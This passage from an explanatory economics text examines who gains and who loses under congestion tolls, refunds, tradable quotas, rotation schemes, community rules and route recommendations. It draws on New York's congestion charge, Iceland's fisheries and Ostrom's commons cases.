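Equal refunds work less well when drivers value time differently. Take the 1.8-hour road again, but suppose an hour is worth £20 to half of the drivers and £5 to the other half. The total cost in money is smallest when the first group takes the narrow road and the second takes the wide one. A toll of £10 brings this about. The table shows the cost of each driver's trip, including time and toll. The last row is for drivers who value an hour at £8 and are too few to affect the traffic.

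| Value of an hour | Equilibrium | Toll, no refund | Toll and equal refund of £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £20 | £20 | £15 |
| £5 | £5 | £9 | £4 |
| £8 | £8 | £14 | £9 |

Without a refund nobody gains, and the drivers who value time least lose £4 each. The refund leaves both large groups better off than at the equilibrium, but the drivers in the last row still lose £1. The time they would save on the quick road is worth too little to them to justify the toll, and the slow road takes too long for the refund to make up for it. In this example, anyone who values an hour at more than £6.25 but less than £10 loses.

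*Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021) reports the same two effects. In its simulations, tolls without refunds increased inequality. Equal refunds or equal allocations of tradable credits can still leave some users worse off. The planner could prevent this by giving the drivers in the middle a larger refund, but would first have to identify them.

### New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, excluding the highways along its edges. The rate is 75% lower at night, and taxi and ride-hail passengers pay a small charge per trip. This is a flat fee for entering an area, not a marginal-cost toll, and the money goes to public transport projects instead of back to drivers.

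The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge, estimates in *ICYMI* (2026), a press release, that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. Traffic has not rebounded since. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds from toll-camera counts that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and ride-hail cars, which make up more than a third of the total, rose by 2%.

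The evidence on speed is more mixed. An MTA report put speeds in the zone up 4% on weekdays and 6.2% at weekends, according to *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*, but the city's own indicator, which tracks yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. Neither figure shows how fast traffic would have moved without the charge. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimated that by combining Google Maps data from other large American cities. Compared with this estimate, speeds in the zone were 11% higher with the charge. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, a drop they attribute to drivers returning as they learned that the roads were faster. All of these figures could be right if traffic in New York would otherwise have slowed.

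Much of the benefit went to people who paid nothing. Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster, because fewer drivers were using those roads to reach Manhattan. These small gains add up because unpriced trips vastly outnumber priced ones. Neighbourhoods across the income range benefited.

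An earlier version of the same study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (January 2026), estimated that drivers heading into the zone gain only if their time is worth more than $153 an hour. Valuing time at $40 an hour, it estimated that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, not counting the toll revenue. As on Pigou's roads, most of those who pay the toll are no better off until the revenue comes back to them in some form.

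Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, model how people choose where to go and how to travel. They estimate that travellers lose about $240 million a year in access to the places they want to reach. The losses fall mostly on Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County in New Jersey, and on people who can't easily switch to public transport or go elsewhere. The MTA's projected net revenue of $450 million a year would be enough to compensate them. For New York City's residents, leaving no group or county worse off would require public transport waits 1 to 2 minutes shorter and subsidies of $100 million to $300 million a year. New Jersey's residents would need about $109 million a year in fare discounts just to break even as a group. At the upper end of these estimates, compensation would use up most of the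 revenue that the MTA wants for building projects.

Opponents had warned that the charge would push traffic and fumes into poorer neighbourhoods, but the NYC Health Department reported in *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) that pollution held steady or improved slightly everywhere it studied. Any improvement was much smaller than the 22% fall within the zone that the MTA's press release announced. Ambulance patients may have gained, as *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found total travel times 63 to 70 seconds shorter. For fire crews the average improvement was one second, and ABC7 New York's *Has Congestion Pricing reduced 911 response times?* (2026) quotes a fire department spokesperson who saw no evidence that the charge had affected responses.

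A toll can in principle leave nobody worse off, even before anyone spends the revenue, if drivers keep a free alternative that also improves. A jammed highway carries fewer cars an hour than a free-flowing one, so a toll that keeps some lanes moving can let more cars through and shorten the queue in the free lanes too. Hall's *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* (2019) estimates that tolling half the lanes of a highway would be a Pareto improvement worth $1,740 a year per road user. This cannot happen in Pigou's model, where a slower road still carries as many cars as drivers send down it.

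### Paying the other herder to stay away

When players are few, they can pay each other directly. Of the two herders who live at different distances from the pasture, the nearer gets 25 and the more distant gets 4 at the equilibrium. At the optimum, the distant herder keeps no animals, and they get 36 and 0. Any payment between 4 and 11 from the nearer herder to the distant one leaves both better off than at the equilibrium. A payment of 7.5 splits the gain evenly, leaving them with 28.5 and 7.5.

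The nearby herder should pay only if the other's animals stay away, so someone has to be able to count them. The group also has to be closed, because strangers could otherwise arrive with cattle and ask for money to leave. Finally, the herders have to agree on a payment between 4 and 11, and they may stay at the equilibrium while they argue over it.

*Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation* (Gao, 2017) replaces the bargain with a tax. Each of N players pays a share (N − 1)/N of any payoff above a personal exemption, and the others divide the money equally. Every player then ends up with 1/N of the total payoff plus or minus a fixed sum, so each does best by making the total as large as possible. The exemptions determine how the total is divided. For the two herders, the tax rate is one half. If the nearby herder has an exemption of 21 and the distant one has none, the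 nearby herder pays half of 36 − 21, or 7.5, which gives the same even split of the gain.

The scheme works for any one-off game in which everyone knows the rules and payoffs. It is quite natural with two players, but with a hundred herders, each would pay 99% tax on anything above their exemption. The tax must also be charged on each herder's payoff after deducting the work they put in. If the collector could see only milk sales, there would be no such deduction, and few herders would do the extra work for 1% of the proceeds.

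### Quotas that players can sell

Tradable quotas organise such payments through a market. The planner sets the total use, divides it into permits and lets the players trade them. On Pigou's roads, the planner could give each driver half a credit a day and charge one credit to use the narrow road. If credits trade at a price worth half an hour, a driver on the narrow road buys half a credit, and a driver on the wide road sells one. Both bear a cost of 3/4, as they would with a toll and an equal refund. More generally, economists have shown that tolls and credits are equally efficient if traffic is predictable, trading costs nothing and the payments don't change how people value their time.

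Who loses depends on how the planner hands out the permits. Suppose the planner issues permits for 6 animals, the optimal number for the two herders' pasture. Each animal then earns the nearby herder 6 and the distant one 3, so the distant herder sells every permit, at a price between 3 and 6. If each starts with 3 permits, the nearby herder pays between 9 and 18 for the other 3 and is left with between 18 and 27. For most prices, this is less than the 25 the nearby herder earned at the equilibrium. If the planner instead divides the permits in proportion to the 5 and 2 animals the herders kept at the equilibrium, the nearby herder has to buy only about 1.7 permits, for between 5 and 10, and both end up better off at any price in that range.

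This helps explain why governments that bring in fishing quotas usually give them out according to past catches. Established boat owners then have little reason to object. But the method gives them a valuable asset for free, and anyone who wants to start fishing later has to buy quota from them. Iceland based its first shares on catches in the early 1980s and made tradable quotas the general rule in its fisheries in the early 1990s. Two fishermen who had no quota complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which concluded in 2007 that giving the original holders a permanent privilege was discriminatory.

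Trading also concentrates the rights. In the herders' market that is the purpose, since the total is largest when one herder holds every permit. In Iceland the ten largest companies came to hold more than half of the quota, although the law allows no single company more than 12%. Boat owners who sold their quota were paid, but deckhands, fish-plant workers and shopkeepers in the ports that lost their boats generally were not, because they had never owned any. A sale can therefore benefit both buyer and seller and still leave a village worse off. Alaska's halibut fishery limits how much quota one person may hold and generally requires new buyers to be on board when the fish are caught. Such rules protect small owners by blocking some trades that would raise total profit.

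### Taking turns on the road

Rotation can reach the optimum without any payments. If the two halves of Pigou's drivers swap roads every day, each driver averages 3/4 hour, the same as with the toll and refund. Helbing's pairs of players learned to alternate by themselves, but a city's drivers would need a timetable.

*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) works out such timetables for connected vehicles whose routes a central dispatcher assigns. A Wardropian cycle is a series of days on which traffic is split optimally among the routes each day and, by the end, everyone making the same trip has had the same average travel time. In the paper's simplest example, three drivers each take 5 minutes at the equilibrium. At the optimum, two take 3 minutes and one takes 6, so if they take turns over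 three days, each driver averages 4 minutes.

There is always a cycle that gives every driver the same average travel time. If the drivers are lined up in the order of their routes and everyone moves one place along each day, then after as many days as there are drivers, each has been in every place once. This can take very long, so Hoffmann and colleagues look for shortcuts. Suppose 18 drivers share three routes, with 4 on a route of 15 minutes, 6 on one of 14 and 8 on one of 9, for an average of 12. Each route has an even number of drivers, so everyone can move two places a day and finish in 9 days instead of 18. Drivers can reach the average sooner if they split into two groups. Eight alternate between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes and average 12 minutes after 2 days, while the other 10 rotate among the remaining places and do so after 5.

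In a simulation of Barcelona with 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations, the median cycle took 11 days with the even-steps method, but 5% of cycles took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule that sends the drivers who have done best onto the slowest routes the next day. It doesn't always reach perfect equality, but after 10 days only 7% of the initial inequality remained, measured by squared differences between drivers. The typical gap was therefore still about a quarter of its original size. Unlike a fixed cycle, the rule also works with traffic that varies from day to day and with drivers who travel only occasionally.

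The differences in these simulations were small. Total travel time was between 1% and 4% lower at the optimum than at the equilibrium in the five networks tested. In Barcelona, the quickest and slowest routes for the same trip differed by less than a minute for 80% of the pairs. A more serious obstacle is that the average trip took longer at the optimum than at the equilibrium for 17.5% of the pairs. Rotation can't help these drivers, because it only shares out the time among people who make the same trip. Like the villagers, they need payment from others. Hoffmann and colleagues propose limiting the planner to divisions of traffic that make no pair worse off on average, but they leave the calculation to later work.

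Drivers also have a reason to cheat, since skipping a turn on the wide road saves half an hour that day. Hoffmann and colleagues mention expulsion as a possible punishment and think drivers might comply even without punishment, because everyone who benefits from the cycle would lose if it collapsed. But one driver's cheating would not make it collapse. On open roads, an expelled driver could take the narrow road every day and arrive in half an hour, while the others kept it quick by taking their turns on the wide road. Expulsion therefore works as a punishment only if something else, such as a camera and a fine, keeps outsiders off the narrow road.

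A rota also ignores that some days matter more to a driver than others. Karma, a credit scheme that several research groups have studied, gives drivers credits that money can't buy. A driver in a hurry bids credits for the quick road, and the system shares out the credits used among all drivers. Suppose that half of Pigou's drivers are in a hurry on any day, that each driver is in a hurry on half of the days, and that being in a hurry makes an hour's travel three times as bad. If being in a hurry doesn't affect which road a driver takes, the average cost of a trip is 2 at the equilibrium and 1.5 under the rota. With credits, drivers use them on the days when they are in a hurry and save them on the others, and the average falls to 1.25.

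Credits of this kind never require the planner to decide whether one person's hurry matters more than another's, because each driver only ranks their own days. But a nurse who is always in a hurry gets no more credits than someone who rarely is. Hoffmann and colleagues add that Karma minimizes total travel time only if someone tunes the auctions to the population, whereas the cycles they propose guarantee the minimum but ignore urgency.

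### Rules that users make themselves

Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes communities that solved the problem without a planner or a market. Her best-known case of rotation is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been quarrelling over the best spots. Over roughly a decade of trial and error, their cooperative drew up a list of named fishing sites, spaced so that a net at one did not block the fish at the next. Each September the fishers draw lots for their starting sites. Each fisher moves one site east every day until January, then moves west, so everyone gets the same chances at the fish migrating along the coast.

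The fishers enforce this rota with little effort, which the drivers could not do. Whoever has the turn at a good site arrives at dawn and will find anyone who has taken it out of turn. The other fishers have reason to back the rightful user, because their own turns depend on the rota being respected. The rota stops fights over sites and the waste that goes with them, but it does not cap the total catch.

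In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 limited total use of the shared alpine pasture by barring villagers from sending more cows there than they could feed over the winter. Officials could check this by counting, and the rule tied each family's herd to the hay it could grow. It did not equalize grazing, since families with more hay land could graze more cows. That probably helped the rule last, because the families with the most power to break it lost the least from it.

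Ostrom found that the arrangements that survived for generations had clear boundaries, so that outsiders could not take what members saved. The users also had a say in the rules, watched one another and began with mild penalties. These cases show that people can restrain themselves without a toll, usually in groups small enough for members to see what the others do. But Ostrom looked for long-lived institutions and compared them with a smaller number of failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, so we can't infer from her cases how often communities succeed.

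### Steering with recommendations

On a large road network, nobody can monitor every driver, but an app can recommend routes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) simulates drivers on Braess's network who learn by trial and error using Q-learning, a standard method. Each driver keeps a score for every route under every signal it might receive, and usually picks the route with the highest score. The recommender knows these scores, so it can choose the signal that leads a driver to the intended route. In the simulations, this steered the drivers to the optimum, even when there were many of them, and having more possible signals made steering easier.

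The drivers end up better off than at the equilibrium, but the method relies on their limitations. Once they avoid the shortcut, any one driver could save half an hour by taking it, whatever the app recommends. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that when very many small drivers know what the others have been told and choose accordingly, the outcomes are the same with or without recommendations. They also suspect that recommendations alone can't steer no-regret learners, who eventually do as well as if they had always taken the best single route.

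Google's experiment avoided this conflict by recommending only alternatives with similar travel times. To reach the optimum, a recommender would need either users who don't check travel times or a way to get users to accept a much longer trip, such as a toll, a credit or the promise of a quick trip tomorrow.

### What the planner has to know

Tolls need less information than direct orders, but how much less depends on the toll. Brown and Marden compare several kinds in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*. To set the right fixed toll for each road, the planner must know the network, the amount of traffic and how sensitive each driver is to tolls. A toll that rises with traffic, and equals the delay that one more driver causes the others, works on any network with any amount of traffic, but it is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if all drivers have the same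 sensitivity and the planner knows it. Suppose the planner assumes an hour is worth £10 to drivers and sets a fixed toll of £5 on Pigou's narrow road. If an hour is really worth £20, three quarters of the drivers take that road and the average trip takes 49 minutes instead of 45.

Brown and Marden propose charging every driver the road's full marginal cost, including the driver's own travel time, multiplied by a large number. The tolls then matter so much more than driving time that drivers with very different sensitivities all choose the road with the lower marginal cost. If sensitivities on Pigou's roads differ by up to a factor of ten, a multiplier of 10 brings total travel time to within 1% of the optimum. But even the least sensitive drivers pay tolls worth about ten hours on either road. Brown and Marden concede that such tolls may be politically impossible and that some people would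 stop travelling, a possibility their model excludes.

Making sure that nobody loses takes even more information. The planner has to know what each player would have had at the equilibrium, which nobody observes once the scheme is running, and what the new arrangement is worth to them. Players have reason to misreport this information if they expect it to affect their payments. If the planner promised an extra refund to drivers who value an hour at £8, many other drivers would claim that they do too. The distant herder, who needs only 4 to be as well off as at the equilibrium, could pretend to have no cost of bringing animals to the pasture and ask for at least 16, which is what each of two herders without such costs would get at the equilibrium.

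Payments can remove players' incentive to lie about how much they value a resource. Suppose the planner auctions the sole use of the pasture for a season, which is worth 36 to the nearby herder and 20.25 to the distant one. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Neither can gain by lying, because a herder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. If the distant herder bid 40, they would win and pay 36 for something worth 20.25 to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction extends this idea by charging each player the loss that their presence causes the others.

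The nearby herder wins, pays 20.25 and keeps 15.75, while the distant one gets nothing, so the payment leaves both worse off than at the equilibrium. If the planner gives each of them half of the payment, they end up with about 25.9 and 10.1, which is better for both than the equilibrium. But the distant herder's refund is half of their own bid, so they have a reason to bid higher. By bidding 35, they would get 17.5 and leave the nearby herder with 18.5, well below that herder's equilibrium payoff of 25.

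Herders will bid honestly only if their refunds don't depend on their own bids. A planner who knew beforehand that the pasture was worth at least 14 to each herder could promise fixed sums adding up to 14, for example 9.5 to the nearby herder and 4.5 to the distant one. Both would do slightly better than at the equilibrium, and the planner would keep the remaining 6.25. But the planner would need to know a good deal about the herders. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the same difficulty arises whenever a buyer and a seller each know privately what a thing is worth to them and either might value it more. No scheme can at once make every worthwhile trade happen, leave neither expecting to lose, and do without outside money.

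With many small players, the conflict nearly disappears. If 1,000 drivers share the toll money equally, a driver who pays a toll worth half an hour gets back less than two seconds' worth of it, too little to affect the choice of road. Equal refunds can therefore return almost all the money while preserving the incentive, but they can't be targeted at the few drivers who still lose. Private information does the most harm when a few large players must bargain, as when two countries share a fish stock and each knows its own costs better than the other does.
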